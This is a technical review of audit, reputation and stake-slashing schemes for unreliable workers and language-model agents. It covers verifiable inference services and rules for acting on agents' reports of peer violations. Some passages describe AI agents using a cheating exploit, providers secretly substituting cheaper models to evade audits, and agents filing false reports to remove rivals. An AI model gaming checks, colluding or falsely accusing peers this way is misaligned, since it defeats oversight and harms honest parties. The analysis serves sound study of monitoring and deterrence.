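Neither theorem covers pools with strategic workers. Christoforou and colleagues model such a worker as one that cheats with some probability q and adjusts q after every task. The worker has an aspiration, which is the least it hopes to earn from a task. If it cheated, q changes by +0.1 × (payment − aspiration). If it worked honestly, q changes by −0.1 × (payment − cost of the work − aspiration). With a payment of 1, and a cost and an aspiration of 0.1 each, this gives four cases:

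| What the worker did | Was it paid? | Change in q |
|---|---|---|
| Cheated | Yes | +0.09 |
| Cheated | No | −0.01 |
| Worked honestly | Yes | −0.08 |
| Worked honestly | No | +0.02 |

Cheating successfully once offsets nine times that the worker cheats and gets nothing. In this model, workers therefore learn to be honest mainly because audits ensure that honest workers get paid, and much less because audits withhold pay from cheaters.

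Earlier work does include a theorem about strategic workers. In *Coping with Unreliable Workers in Internet-based Computing*, Christoforou, Fernández Anta and colleagues (2018) extended a 2013 study in which the master uses the same group in every round and all its members are always available. They prove that EXPONENTIAL achieves eventual correctness exactly when the group contains at least one faithful or strategic worker, provided the payment covers every strategic worker's cost and aspiration. Under that payment condition, one strategic worker is enough even if the other eight workers are always wrong.

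The proof requires that if one set of workers outweighs another, it still does so after an audit in which everyone was right. EXPONENTIAL has this property because right answers leave its scores unchanged, but LINEAR and BOINC lack it. In the fixed-group version of LINEAR, a worker's score is (c + 1)/(a + 2), where a is the number of audits and c is the number the worker passed. Suppose that one worker has passed nine audits and four others have failed all nine. The first worker's score is 10/11, and the other four have a combined score of 4/11. If everyone is right in the next three audits, the scores become 13/14 and 16/14, so the four workers that failed nine audits outweigh the one that passed them all.

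The evidence on strategic workers in pools from which the master selects comes only from simulations. Christoforou and colleagues simulated pools of 5, 9 and 99 workers, with strategic and always-wrong workers in ratios of 5 to 4, 4 to 5 and 1 to 8. The master chose five workers per round, and the strategic workers began by cheating half the time. They ran each setting 100 times, ending each run when p reached the floor.

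No score was best on every measure. BOINC let almost no wrong results through, but it needed at least twice as many audits as EXPONENTIAL, and the difference grew with the size of the pool. Some of these extra audits occur even when every worker is honest. With five honest workers and p starting at 0.5, p reaches its floor after 10 audits under LINEAR and EXPONENTIAL. BOINC needs 29, because p climbs to 1 while all the scores are still zero. EXPONENTIAL accepted more wrong results, and both it and BOINC took longer in larger pools, where the master had to try out more workers. LINEAR did best in the largest pools and showed no such trend, which surprised Christoforou and colleagues. Starting with p = 1 made the outcomes less variable, and they recommend it when the master has no information about its pool.

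The simulations also included workers that were sometimes offline. In the hardest case, a pool of nine strategic workers had only one that was always available. The master kept accepting wrong results for a few rounds after the audit probability p reached its minimum. Some workers that had not yet learned to be honest had higher scores than the one that was always available. A low audit rate therefore shows that recent audits found little weight behind wrong answers, but the master may still be accepting some.

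In the fixed-group simulations by Christoforou and colleagues, payments and audits alone were enough when all nine workers were strategic, and the master reached the floor slightly sooner without scores than with them. With five always-wrong workers and four strategic ones, a master without scores had to audit every round. With EXPONENTIAL, the master took about the same time to reach the floor whether there were four, five or eight always-wrong workers, but with LINEAR it took longer as their number grew.

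Real strategic workers may not stay honest when the audit probability p is at its floor of 0.01. Under the opening section's simple rule, where the master accepts every unaudited answer, honest work paid better only if p exceeded 0.1. At p = 0.01, the vote has to supply the rest of the incentive. A worker that cheats alone loses the vote and earns nothing. But if three of five equally weighted workers send the same wrong answer, each earns 0.99 on average until an audit lowers their scores, compared with 0.9 for honest work. A strategic member, in the sense used here, would work this out, but the simulated workers never discover it because they stop trying to cheat once their q reaches zero.

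*Multi-round Master-Worker Computing* (2015) assumes that workers look ahead instead of following the learning rule. If one departs from the agreed behaviour, the others change theirs to penalize it, so a rational worker does not depart. In a pool that also includes error-prone workers, the workers would have to distinguish deliberate departures from mistakes, or a single mistake could trigger the penalty.

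A master can also make up for rare audits by raising the amount at stake in each one. If it divides every audited payment by the audit probability, the average payment is the same at any audit rate, but its variance grows as audits become rarer. For a payment of 1, the variance is 1 at an audit rate of 50%, 19 at 5% and 99 at 1%. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies such payments to language-model agents and replays the same reports with audit rates from 5% to 100%. At lower rates, the variance and the largest payments rose sharply, and more rounds passed with no agent audited. The replay kept the reports fixed, so it does not measure how agents would respond to more erratic payments.

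### Forgiving and unforgiving scores

The choice of formula matters most when the pool contains more than one type of unreliable worker. In a simpler case with only one such type, the master must choose the same five workers every time, one faithful and four always-wrong. Under LINEAR, the faithful worker's score stays at 1, and each always-wrong worker's score is 1/(k + 1) after k audits. The four always-wrong scores add up to 1 after three audits and 0.8 after four, so the faithful worker outweighs them after four audits. Under EXPONENTIAL with a factor of 0.5, they add up to 1 after two audits and 0.5 after three, so three audits are enough. Under BOINC, the always-wrong workers never have any weight, but the faithful worker has no weight until its tenth audit.

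These counts rise if the pool has more always-wrong workers in reserve, because the master replaces the ones it catches with others that still have a perfect score. With eight always-wrong workers in a pool of nine, the master can need up to eight audits under LINEAR and six under EXPONENTIAL.

The table adds two other workers. One passes 99 audits and gives wrong answers from then on. The other gets 2% of its tasks wrong by accident.

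| | LINEAR | EXPONENTIAL (0.5) | BOINC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score before any audit | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Audits before one faithful worker outweighs four always-wrong ones | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| Score after 99 right answers and 1 caught error | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Score after 99 right answers and 100 caught errors | 0.5 | Practically 0 | 0 |
| Typical score after 500 audits with 2% errors | 0.98 | 0.001 | 0 about 18% of the time, otherwise at least 0.9 |

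LINEAR is slow to lower the score of a worker that turns bad. At an audit rate of 1%, the master catches the worker once per 100 tasks on average. Its score falls to one half after 100 caught errors, which takes about 10,000 tasks. The audit rate doesn't rise in response, because a single worker in a group of five with equal weights holds only a fifth of the total, well below the tolerance of one half.

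A single arbitrarily faulty worker in a group of five loses every vote in which the other four are right, but three that agree on a wrong answer win. Suppose a fixed group has two faithful workers and three arbitrarily faulty ones, all five have passed 99 audits, and the three then start sending the same wrong answer every time. Under EXPONENTIAL, an average of 99 wrong results get through before an audit first catches the three. That audit cuts their combined weight from 3 to 1.5, and the two faithful workers win every vote from then on. BOINC also stops them at the first catch. Under LINEAR, the master has to catch them 51 times, and about 480 wrong results get through even though the audit rate rises as it catches them.

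The three can do even better against LINEAR by lying in only one task out of a hundred. Their scores then stay close to 0.99 forever, and they win the vote whenever they lie. EXPONENTIAL still stops them the first time the master catches them, so spreading out the lies only delays that. It limits the total damage a patient adversary can do because it counts how many times the master has caught a worker, while LINEAR in effect measures only how often the worker is wrong.

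Selecting workers by rank makes LINEAR somewhat stricter than its formula alone. A worker caught in one error can never regain a score of exactly 1, so it ranks below every equally responsive worker with a clean record, including a newcomer that the master has never audited. If the pool has enough clean workers that always reply, each of the three liars loses its place after being caught once. But the ranking multiplies reputation by responsiveness, so a liar with a score of 0.99 that is always online outranks a faithful worker that answers 40% of its requests. Half of BOINC's computers are available less than 40% of the time.

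The unforgiving scores also penalize workers that make occasional errors. A worker with a 2% error rate gets about ten answers wrong in 500 audits. Its EXPONENTIAL score is then about 0.001, the same as that of an always-wrong worker after ten audits. Under BOINC, a worker has no weight unless its last ten audited answers were all right. The chance of that for this worker is 0.98 to the power of ten, or 82%, so it has no weight 18% of the time. Once its score falls to zero, it needs about 11 further audits on average to recover, and it may never get them if n others already have positive scores.

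This loss is substantial on real machines. In *Characterizing Result Errors in Internet Desktop Grids*, Kondo, Araujo and colleagues (2006) collected three months of results from about 4,400 home computers in a BOINC project and analysed the roughly 600 that had contributed more than a week of processor time. On average, 0.2% of a computer's results were wrong, but about 35% of the computers returned at least one wrong result. Banning every computer that erred and discarding its work would have reduced the valid output by about 40%. Banning only the worst tenth of those that erred would have removed 70% of the errors and less than 5% of the valid output. The true error rates may have been higher, since the checks detected only results with the wrong format or implausible values.

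Rare audits also miss most of an error-prone worker's mistakes. A worker with a 2% error rate makes about 200 errors in 10,000 tasks, and a 1% audit rate catches about two of them. Kondo and colleagues give the chance that a worker escapes detection for m tasks as (1 − audit rate × error rate)ᵐ. At the same audit rate, this worker has an 82% chance of escaping detection for 1,000 tasks, while a worker who is always wrong has only a 37% chance of escaping it for 100. Occasional audits therefore remove the worst workers quickly but leave most of the slightly unreliable ones in the pool.

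Both kinds of score also depend on a worker's past resembling its future, and Kondo and colleagues found that it often doesn't, even when the worker has no ill intent. Computers had long periods without errors, followed by bursts of them. About half of the computers that erred in a given week, fortnight or month had not erred in the one before. An overheating processor can build up a long run of valid results and then start to fail, leaving much the same record as an adversary would. Kondo and colleagues recommend voting for this reason, since a vote compares answers to the same task and needs no history. They found little sign that different computers erred at the same time. If three workers each have an independent 0.2% chance of error, a majority of them is wrong about 12 times in a million. Their errors would not be independent if an adversary controlled several of them.

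The fixed-group study simulated a sudden change in which five of nine strategic workers became always-wrong after 500 rounds, and the result favours LINEAR. The master returned to eventual correctness within a few hundred rounds under every score, fastest under LINEAR and more slowly under EXPONENTIAL. In the earlier calculation, one catch was enough because the faithful workers had perfect records. In the simulation, all nine had cheated while learning, and under EXPONENTIAL the scores of the four that stayed honest never recovered. The master had to catch the other five repeatedly until their scores were lower still. Under LINEAR, the honest four's scores rose while the other five's fell, although the master also had to audit far more often during the change.

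### What the model leaves out

The assumption that workers do not know about their scores is most plausible for a fixed group in which every member receives every task. In a large pool, a worker could notice that tasks have stopped arriving and infer that it is being scored. Knowing about the score would give a strategic worker another reason to be honest, because a high score brings more paid work, but it would also let the worker deliberately build up a high score and then exploit it.

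The model also assumes that each task has exactly one right answer, which the master can compute. Even numerical tasks do not always meet this assumption. Different processors round numbers differently, so *SETI@home* accepted results that differed slightly. Some physical simulations magnify these differences until the results of two honest workers no longer match, so BOINC can send all copies of such a job to computers of the same type.

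Most work given to language-model agents fits the assumption less well, because two good answers to an open question may have little in common. The *DRF* (2025) framework selects language-model agents by reputation from pools of 6, 12 and 18. Each agent has one DeepSeek-R1 model that performs tasks and another that evaluates them. Such an evaluator can handle tasks with no single right answer, but it may share the blind spots of the model whose work it checks. The guarantees above do not apply in that case, because they all depend on audits that are never wrong.

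## Stakes and penalties over repeated tasks

A master that can only withhold pay has to audit fairly often, more than 10% of the time in the volunteer-computing example. If each member puts up a deposit in advance, called a stake, cheaters have more to lose and the master can audit less. At an audit rate of 1%, the master there could deter cheating by slashing (confiscating) at least nine times a task's pay for each wrong answer it catches.

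### The one-round condition

Some blockchain services use stakes to deter providers from secretly running a cheaper language model than the one they agreed to run. The service reruns a random sample of queries and slashes the stake of any provider whose answers do not match. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes one such service, also called EigenAI. Its operators pledge deposits through EigenLayer, which lets people use currency already staked on the Ethereum blockchain to secure other services too.

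Let S be the provider's stake, p the probability of an audit, f the fraction of the stake that the service slashes after catching a wrong answer, and g the amount a provider saves by cheating on one task. Cheating gains g and costs p × f × S on average, so it does not pay in a single round if

pfS ≥ g.

Suppose a task pays 1, cheating saves 0.25, and the service audits 1% of answers and slashes 20% of the stake when it catches cheating. Deterring cheating then requires a stake of at least 0.25/(0.01 × 0.2) = 125 times the provider's pay for one task.

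This version assumes that a cheater caught by an audit still keeps its gain. Alves and colleagues assume that it keeps the gain only if nobody challenges the answer, which makes the necessary penalty smaller. The difference is negligible when audits are rare, but at an audit rate of 50%, deterring a cheater that keeps its gain takes roughly twice the stake, as *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026) notes in a similar analysis of supply-chain records.

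### Why the condition fails over many rounds

*Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) shows that repeated play can weaken deterrence when slashing takes only a fraction of the stake, whereas *ECO/CPO-DAG* assumes that repeated play only strengthens it. In the former paper's example, the first slash reduces the stake from 125 to 100. The expected penalty for cheating on the next task then falls from 0.25 to 0.20, but cheating still saves 0.25.

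To work out the effect over many rounds, let δ be the value of a payment in the next round relative to one now. In this model δ mostly reflects the chance that the provider will still be working for the service. Suppose the provider cheats every time:

1. In each round, the service catches the provider with probability p and slashes a fraction f of what remains. After t rounds, the expected stake is S(1 − pf)ᵗ.
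2. The expected penalty in that round is therefore pfS(1 − pf)ᵗ, which shrinks over time. The saving is always g.
3. Adding up all rounds with discounting, the savings are worth g/(1 − δ) and the penalties cost pfS/(1 − δ + δpf).

The penalties are at least as large as the savings only if

pfS ≥ g(1 + δpf/(1 − δ)).

With δ = 0.95, p = 0.01 and f = 0.2, the term in brackets is 1.038, so the provider needs a stake of 129.75, 3.8% more than the 125 the one-round condition requires.

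Dividing by pf shows where the extra stake comes from:

S ≥ g/(pf) + δg/(1 − δ).

The first term is the one-round requirement, and the second is the discounted value of what the provider could save by cheating in later rounds. In the example, the second term is 19 × 0.25 = 4.75, regardless of the audit rate and slashed fraction. This is small compared with the first term because rare audits already require a large stake. If the service audited 20% of answers and slashed half the stake each time, the one-round requirement would be only 2.5, and adding 4.75 would almost triple it. As δ approaches 1, the second term grows without limit, because a provider can never lose more than its stake, however long it cheats.

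Even the corrected stake protects the service only until the first slash. A 20% slash reduces the stake from 129.75 to 103.8, which is below the one-round requirement, so from then on the provider gains by cheating. An honest provider slashed by mistake would also gain by cheating. A service could avoid this by making providers top up their stakes after every slash, so that the one-round condition holds in every round.

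### Do deployed services have this gap?

Shang and colleagues apply their formula to EigenAI and two similar protocols, VeriLLM and Sertn AVS. At δ = 0.95, they report that constant cheating would raise a provider's income by 5.4–8.2% on EigenAI, 2.6–3.9% on VeriLLM and 1.5–2.5% on Sertn. They conclude that all three protocols pass the one-round test but fail over repeated rounds.

Their own numbers do not support this conclusion. They put actual stakes at 1,000 to 10,000 times the reward for a query, but with the parameters they use for EigenAI, the corrected condition requires only about 130 times the reward. The reported percentages assume that the stake barely satisfies the one-round condition. Even on that assumption, Sertn's parameters (a 0.5% audit rate, 10% slashing and a saving of 15–25% of the reward) give a gain of about 0.14–0.24%, roughly a tenth of the reported figure. Shang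 and colleagues attribute the audit rates and slashed fractions to the protocols' documents, but Alves and colleagues give neither number for EigenAI and leave both to EigenLayer's governance.

Other features of the calibration understate the gap. The discount factor covers one day, but the provider saves money on every query, and the service samples queries individually for audit. If a provider answers 100 queries a day and δ is 0.95 per day, the required stake rises from 130 rewards to about 610. At 1,000 queries a day it is about 5,000, in the middle of the range of actual stakes. Shang and colleagues also estimate that 0.5–1.5% of operators leave each day, which implies a daily δ of about 0.985 to 0.995, rather than the 0.92 to 0.98 they use. With a δ of 0.99 and 1,000 queries a day, the required stake is about 25,000 rewards, more than any stake in their range. So the gap may be real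 for busy providers, but showing that requires data on how many queries each stake covers.

### A repair that uses the provider's history

Shang and colleagues propose three changes, each of which makes a provider's treatment depend on more than its current stake:

- *More audits after suspicious behaviour.* The service keeps a suspicion score based on unusual outputs, changes in response time or length, and disagreement with other providers on duplicated queries. In their suggested settings, the audit rate is 1% plus half the score, which lies between 0 and 1.
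- *Larger penalties for providers with bad records.* The service estimates the probability that the provider is a cheater, starting at 5%. It slashes 20% of the stake plus 30% times this probability.
- *Delayed withdrawal.* After a provider asks for its stake back, the service can still slash it for 200 rounds, though the amount at risk falls steadily. This makes it harder to cheat and then leave.

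In simulations with frequent audits and deliberately weak initial penalties, the most profitable constant rate of cheating raised income by 6.2% under the new rules, compared with 9.4% and 13.6% under two versions of ordinary slashing. Cheating and then leaving still gained 9.3%. When the initial penalty was 20% of the stake, as Shang and colleagues assume for EigenAI, cheating and then leaving was no longer profitable on average, but the best constant rate still gained about 2.9%, a gain that disappeared when the initial penalty was 30%.

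The theoretical guarantee covers only providers that cheat at a constant rate, and it requires the suspicion score to rise when a provider cheats. Shang and colleagues tested this requirement on nine pairs of Qwen2.5 models, each with a larger or more precise promised model and a cheaper substitute. The signal rose with the share of substituted answers in all nine pairs, but the prompts came from templates and nobody had tuned the substitutes to avoid detection. If a substitute matched the promised model on every signal, extra audits would never begin.

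Shang and colleagues also claim that the new rules reduce the necessary stake by 7% to 43% at the audit rate they assume for EigenAI, but this claim is doubtful. At δ = 0.95, the rules require a stake of 120.4. If the penalty depends on the record before the audit, as in their formula, a provider with a spotless record faces an expected penalty of about 0.241 for cheating once, which is less than the 0.25 it saves. Shang and colleagues themselves prove that a rule must meet the one-round condition to be safe over many rounds.

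A provider's future income can also serve as a kind of stake. In *AME* (Shi, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a framework for dividing the revenue from AI-generated images, a computing provider's later earnings rise with its reputation. Suppose honest work costs 60% of a task's revenue, cheating saves 80% of that cost, and the service audits 10% of tasks. If a provider that fails an audit loses its payment for the task, deterring cheating also requires a stake of 3.8 times the task's revenue. If failing an audit also costs the provider future business worth two tasks' revenue, a stake of 1.8 times the revenue is enough. In a simulation of 100 learning agents with stakes and 10% audits, honest behaviour rose from 89.1% to 95.7% when reputation also affected income. Shi and colleagues estimate that reputation had the same effect as raising the audit rate to about 14%. The simulation included only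 agents that respond to payoffs, not agents that fail arbitrarily.

### What penalties do to faulty and error-prone members

Threats don't deter an arbitrarily faulty member, so slashing stops it only when its stake falls low enough for the service to eject it. Suppose the service ejects members whose stake drops below a tenth of the original. If each slash takes 20% of the remaining stake, ejection takes 11 slashes, because 0.8¹⁰ is about 0.11 and 0.8¹¹ is about 0.09. With a 1% audit rate, the member gives 1,100 wrong answers on average before it is ejected. If the service pays on delivery, as Shang and colleagues assume, the member collects 1,100 rewards and loses about 119 in stake.

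A member that spreads out its wrong answers gives the same expected number of them, but it can choose the tasks where they do the most harm. A member that lies only once, on the most important task, has a 99% chance of escaping an audit. A larger deposit doesn't help either if the minimum stake is fixed. A member that deposits 100 times the minimum instead of 10 times can survive 20 slashes instead of 10, and gives about 2,100 wrong answers before it is ejected.

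The repair by Shang and colleagues works much better against a member that is always and visibly wrong. If its answers raise as much suspicion as a cheaper model's do in their calibration, the audit rate rises above 20%, and the member lasts roughly 50 tasks instead of 1,100. A member that behaves normally except in a few chosen tasks raises little suspicion.

Stakes can still prevent attackers from recruiting strategic members. *STAKESURE* (2024) considers an outsider who bribes a third of a blockchain's validators, the members who check and approve transactions. A validator that takes the bribe loses its stake if the attack fails, so the outsider has to offer more than it would without this penalty. This protection depends on validators caring about their stakes, and it doesn't stop validators the outsider already controls. Stakes also make it more expensive to enter a pool under many names.

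An error-prone member, by contrast, pays for mistakes it cannot avoid. If it gets a fraction e of its answers wrong, its expected loss per task is e × pfS. When the one-round condition holds with equality, pfS equals g, so the expected loss is eg, regardless of the audit rate and the slashed fraction. With a 2% error rate and a saving of 0.25, the member loses 0.005 per task, or half a percent of its pay.

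This average loss is small, but each penalty is large. The service catches the member once in 5,000 tasks and takes 25 rewards each time. The average loss also grows in proportion to any extra stake the designer demands as a safety margin. With a stake of 1,000 rewards, the low end of the range that Shang and colleagues report, the member loses 4% of its pay on average. With a stake of 10,000 rewards, it loses 40%, and each slash takes 2,000 rewards.

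Errors also slightly weaken the incentive to work, because a member that works honestly still risks a penalty. With a 2% error rate, the one-round stake rises from 125 to 127.6.

Shang and colleagues prove that the one-round condition is enough to deter cheating over repeated tasks if a member loses its whole stake and is ejected the first time it is caught. A cheater then also loses all its future rewards. In the example, a provider that cheats until it is caught can expect a discounted income of 16.8 rewards, compared with 20 for honest work. The table compares full and partial slashing at an audit rate of 1%, where members are ejected once their stake falls below a tenth of its original size.

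| | Slash 20% of a stake of 130 | Slash all of a stake of 25 | Slash all of a stake of 130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake lost at the first catch | 26 | 25 | 130 |
| Wrong answers before an always-wrong member leaves | 1,100 | 100 | 100 |
| Expected initial loss per task with 2% errors | 0.0052 | 0.005 | 0.026 |
| Tasks before a member with 2% errors leaves | 55,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

Full slashing needs a much smaller stake than partial slashing to deter strategic members, and it removes faulty members eleven times as fast, whether they are always wrong or only error-prone. A member ejected for an honest mistake loses its stake and its future income, which at δ = 0.95 is worth another 19 rewards. If the designer keeps the larger stake, as Shang and colleagues do in their simulations of full slashing, an honest mistake costs five times as much as under partial slashing.

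Their own repair also punishes honest error harshly, though less obviously. After a single failed audit, it sets the estimated probability that the provider is a cheater to 100%, and under their updating formula no number of clean audits can lower it. A faithful provider that fails one audit therefore loses half its remaining stake at every later mistake.

### When the checkers are wrong

The analysis so far assumes that audits are always correct. Suppose instead that an audit catches a cheater with probability d but also fails honest work with probability w. Honest members then face penalties too, so cheating raises the chance of failing an audit by only d − w, and the one-round condition becomes pfS(d − w) ≥ g. When the two sides are equal, an honest member loses gw/(d − w) per task on average. If d is 50% and w is 5%, this is about a ninth of the saving from cheating. If d falls to 10%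 and w stays at 5%, honest members lose as much as the whole saving.

Rerunning a language model can produce false alarms because the rounding differences between processors, described earlier, may change the text. Shang and colleagues give this as one reason deployed services slash only part of a stake. Alves and colleagues try to eliminate the false alarms by fixing the software, the random seed and the type of processor. Every output matched exactly in 10,000 runs on H100 processors, but none matched between A100 and H100 processors. Alves and colleagues claim that honest operators never suffer a penalty, but faulty memory caused mismatches during their tests until they turned on error correction. An operator with a hardware fault like those in volunteers' home computers would fail the check. The check covers only whether the operator ran the promised model, so an operator that did so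 passes even if the model's answer is false.

Many tasks for language-model agents have no exact output to compare, so other agents or people have to judge the work. In *AgentCity*, a design for an economy of agents with different owners, Ruan and Zhang (2026) assume the following detection rates, which they did not measure.

| Manipulation | Comparing digital fingerprints | Three agents as checkers | Human review |
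|---|---|---|---|
| A different output | About 100% | About 100% | About 100% |
| Right format, wrong meaning | About 0% | 33–67% | 70–90% |
| Wasted computing resources | About 0% | About 0% | 20–40% |
| Deliberate delay | About 0% | 67% | At least 90% |

Ruan and Zhang assume that each honest checker has a 50% chance of noticing an answer with the right format but the wrong meaning. They count the answer as detected if at least two of the three checkers are honest and at least one honest checker notices the problem. The detection rate is then 87.5% with three honest checkers, 75% with two, and zero if two or more collude with the cheater. They also assume that each checker independently has a 12% chance of colluding, which makes the overall detection rate 80.5%.

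Under Ruan and Zhang's deterrence condition, the stake must exceed the profit from cheating divided by the product of the detection rate and the slashed fraction. If a cheater could take the full value of a task, a detection rate of 80.5% and a slashed fraction of 33% would require a stake of at least 1/(0.805 × 0.33), or about 3.76 times that value. A $100,000 task would need a stake of about $376,000. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that their prototype's smallest stake, worth 38 cents, deters cheating only when the profit is below about 10 cents. They also point out that no stake can deter a manipulation that the checkers never detect.

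The estimate of 3.76 is probably too low even if the assumed rates are right. When two approvals out of three are enough to accept an answer, at least two checkers must notice a problem to block it. This happens 50% of the time with three honest checkers and 25% of the time with one colluder. The average detection rate is then about 41%, and the necessary stake is about 7.4 times the task's value. Ruan and Zhang consider checkers that share blind spots. If all honest checkers notice exactly the same problems, their formula gives a detection rate of 48% and a stake of 6.3 times the value. Using five independent checkers instead of three reduces the stake to 3.2 times the value but requires two more agents.

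These calculations leave out false alarms. With a stake of 3.76 times the task's value, a mistaken slash of 33% costs an honest agent 1.24 times that value. AgentCity has an insurance pool, funded by 1% of task budgets, from which a human reviewer can compensate honest agents. The pool can help error-prone members without removing the deterrent to cheating only if the reviewer can distinguish accidents from cheating.

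Colluding verifiers can falsely accuse honest members as well as protect cheaters. In EigenAI, a committee of verifiers reruns a disputed query, and the operator loses its stake unless at least two-thirds of them obtain the same output. Challengers and verifiers share part of the slashed stake, so colluders who make up slightly more than a third of a committee can profit from penalizing an honest operator. Alves and colleagues assume that at least two-thirds of the verifiers' stake is honest, but an honest verifier with faulty memory may also get a different output and vote against the operator. In a committee of nine, three colluders and one such verifier are enough to make an honest operator lose its stake.

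## Reputation for agents that report one another's violations

When agents can see one another's work, a platform can have them do some of the checking by asking them to report rule violations, then deciding which reports to act on. Some language-model agents already report their peers. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes a swarm of mathematical agents at DeepMind in which a way of cheating spread through a shared library. About 9% of the agents used it, and another 5% did so after hesitating. A further 24% refused and acted against it, for example by alerting other agents and filing bug reports.

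An agent can use a false report to remove an innocent rival from the pool. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tested five rules for acting on reports in pools where half the agents were bad.

### Agents that accuse their rivals

Ye and Steinhardt simulated three environments, each with its own norms, or rules of conduct:

- In *social*, each agent advertises a product. Every round, 64 simulated users vote for the post they like best, and an agent's reward is its number of votes. The norms forbid deceptive claims, among other things.
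- In *chatbot*, two agents answer the same request and five simulated users pick the better answer. The winner gets 1. The norms forbid harmful content and privacy violations.
- In *fishing*, agents take up to 100 fish a round from a shared lake. If the stock falls below 100, the fishery collapses and nobody earns anything more. The norms require sustainable fishing and honest reporting of catches.

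A run lasts up to 15 rounds, and the main results are averages over eight random seeds. An agent that the platform removes earns nothing from then on.

Ye and Steinhardt made some bad agents by training them on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three environments. To check that any difference came from the content of the training, they trained the good agents in the same pools on good advice and secure code. They made other bad agents by prompting alone. In one prompt, they told the agent to win at all costs. In a second, they also hinted that it could use the enforcement mechanism to eliminate competitors, and in a third, they explicitly told it to file reports for that purpose.

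The trained bad agents broke norms far more often than the good ones, despite instructions to comply. In *social* and *chatbot*, they also filed a much larger share of false reports, meaning reports against agents that a separate judge model had not flagged. Under the simplest rule, which removes any reported agent, the platform lost good agents nearly as fast as bad ones in these two environments. Some bad agents wrote in their reasoning that they were reporting an agent because it sold a similar product. A second model family, GPT-OSS-120B, showed the same pattern.

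In *fishing*, the trained bad agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt take this contrast as evidence that the abuse is strategic. They argue that an advertiser benefits from removing any competitor, whereas a fisher gains most from removing those who overfish.

The payoffs only partly support this. Advertisers share a fixed number of votes, so each removal leaves more for the rest. But a chatbot meets one opponent per round, so removing a typical rival improves its place on the leaderboard without making it more likely to win the next match. In the fishery, the lake replaces at most 225 fish per round, so removing even a moderate fisher leaves more for the others. Reports there may be accurate simply because every fisher sees everyone's catch. When Ye and Steinhardt varied the number of agents from 16 to 64 in *social* and *chatbot*, the rate of false reports hardly changed.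 They suggest that abuse may pay at any level of competition, or that current models are not sophisticated enough to adjust.

The experiments therefore give good evidence that narrow training on harmful data can lead to false accusations, but weaker evidence that the agents weigh the gains from making them. The evidence is cleanest in *social*. In *chatbot*, Ye and Steinhardt also instructed all agents to think about their leaderboard standing and whether to report their last opponent, which may have suggested a connection between the two. A designer would be safer treating such agents as arbitrarily faulty than relying on penalties to deter them.

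### Five rules for acting on a report

The simplest rule, *Naive*, removes every reported agent at once.

*Checked* adds a verifier, a small language model (Qwen3-0.6B) that scores each report using the accused agent's last three rounds of actions and the reporter's reason. The score is 0 for no violation, 0.5 for uncertain or 1 for a clear violation, and the platform removes the accused only if the score is 1. A liar faces no penalty for a rejected report and can file another in the next round.

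*Backfire* works like *Checked*, but it also removes the reporter if the verifier rejects the report, so a good agent that files one mistaken report gets the same penalty as a habitual liar.

*RepVote* gives each reporter a reputation score instead. If the verifier has confirmed v of an agent's reports and rejected f, the score is

(2 + v)/(3 + v + f).

A new reporter starts with a score of 2/3. When it reports another agent, the platform adds the reporter's score to the accused agent's suspicion total. The verifier checks the case only when that total reaches 2/3. After the check, the platform updates the scores of everyone who contributed and resets the total to zero. One report from a new agent therefore triggers a check. If the verifier rejects the report, the agent's score falls to 1/2, and its next report needs support from another agent to trigger a check.

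*EscRepVote* makes each rejected report count for more than the one before. The first adds 3 to the bottom of the fraction, the second adds 6 and the third adds 9, so the score becomes

(2 + v)/(3 + v + 3(1 + 2 + … + f)).

Ye and Steinhardt call the multiplier k and set it to 3. With this value, a new agent's first rejected report cuts its score from 2/3 to 1/3, and a second cuts it to 1/6.

Scores of this kind go back to *The Beta Reputation System*, in which Jøsang and Ismail (2002) model an agent's chance of behaving well with a beta distribution, a standard way of describing uncertainty about a probability, and base its rating on the average. With no prior information, seven good experiences and one bad one give an average of 0.8. Jøsang and Ismail also give more weight to feedback from agents with good reputations. In *A Robust Reputation System for P2P and Mobile Ad-hoc Networks*, Buchegger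 and Le Boudec (2004) point out that this weighting has a weakness, because an agent can do its ordinary work well and still lie about others. They keep one rating for how an agent behaves and another for how honestly it reports. RepVote and EscRepVote score only an agent's reports.

Buchegger and Le Boudec also decide against punishing liars. The first witness of misbehaviour necessarily contradicts what everyone else believes, so punishing unusual reports would discourage the most useful ones. Their system reduces an untrusted reporter's influence but imposes no other penalty. RepVote and EscRepVote follow the same principle, while Backfire does not.

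### Mixing true and false reports

Under every rule except Naive, a false report removes its target only if the verifier wrongly confirms it. The reputation score limits how often an agent can make false reports.

RepVote only loosely limits false reports. If an agent lies in a fraction p of its reports and the verifier is always right, its score approaches 1 − p. An agent that files two true reports for every false one keeps its starting score of 2/3 indefinitely, and a single report from it is still enough to trigger a check. Ye and Steinhardt call this reputation laundering. Even with two false reports for every true one, the score settles at 1/3, where any two reports against the same target trigger a check.

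Multiplying every rejected report by 3, without escalation, makes laundering harder. An agent then needs six confirmed reports to offset each rejected one, so it can lie in one report out of seven. With escalation, offsetting one rejected report takes six confirmed ones, offsetting two takes 18 in total, and offsetting three takes 36. Out of 400 reports, a liar can make 133 false ones and keep its reputation at or above 2/3 under RepVote, compared with 57 under a fixed multiplier of 3 and 10 under EscRepVote. The number of lies it can tell grows in proportion to the number of reports under the first two rules, but only with the square root of that number under EscRepVote.

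These calculations cover one agent that reports alone and follows a fixed plan. Ye and Steinhardt note that the calculations leave out coordinated liars, liars that adapt to their current score, and verifier errors. Coordination helps liars considerably because the scores of several reporters add up. Under EscRepVote, two agents can still trigger a check together even if each one's only previous report was false.

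### How the five rules performed

Ye and Steinhardt tracked the share of norm violators and the share of compliant agents that the platform had removed over each run. They plotted one against the other and divided the area under the curve by the area that random removal would give. A result of 1 is no better than chance, and higher results are better.

The table summarizes the published results for 12 settings, which combine three environments with four kinds of bad agent. The averages are simple means over all the settings.

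| Rule | Lowest result | Highest result | Average | Settings in which it did best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.74 | 3.14 | 1.36 | 0 |
| Checked | 0.92 | 5.07 | 2.17 | 2 |
| Backfire | 0.72 | 6.83 | 3.03 | 5 |
| RepVote | 1.25 | 7.65 | 2.58 | 1 |
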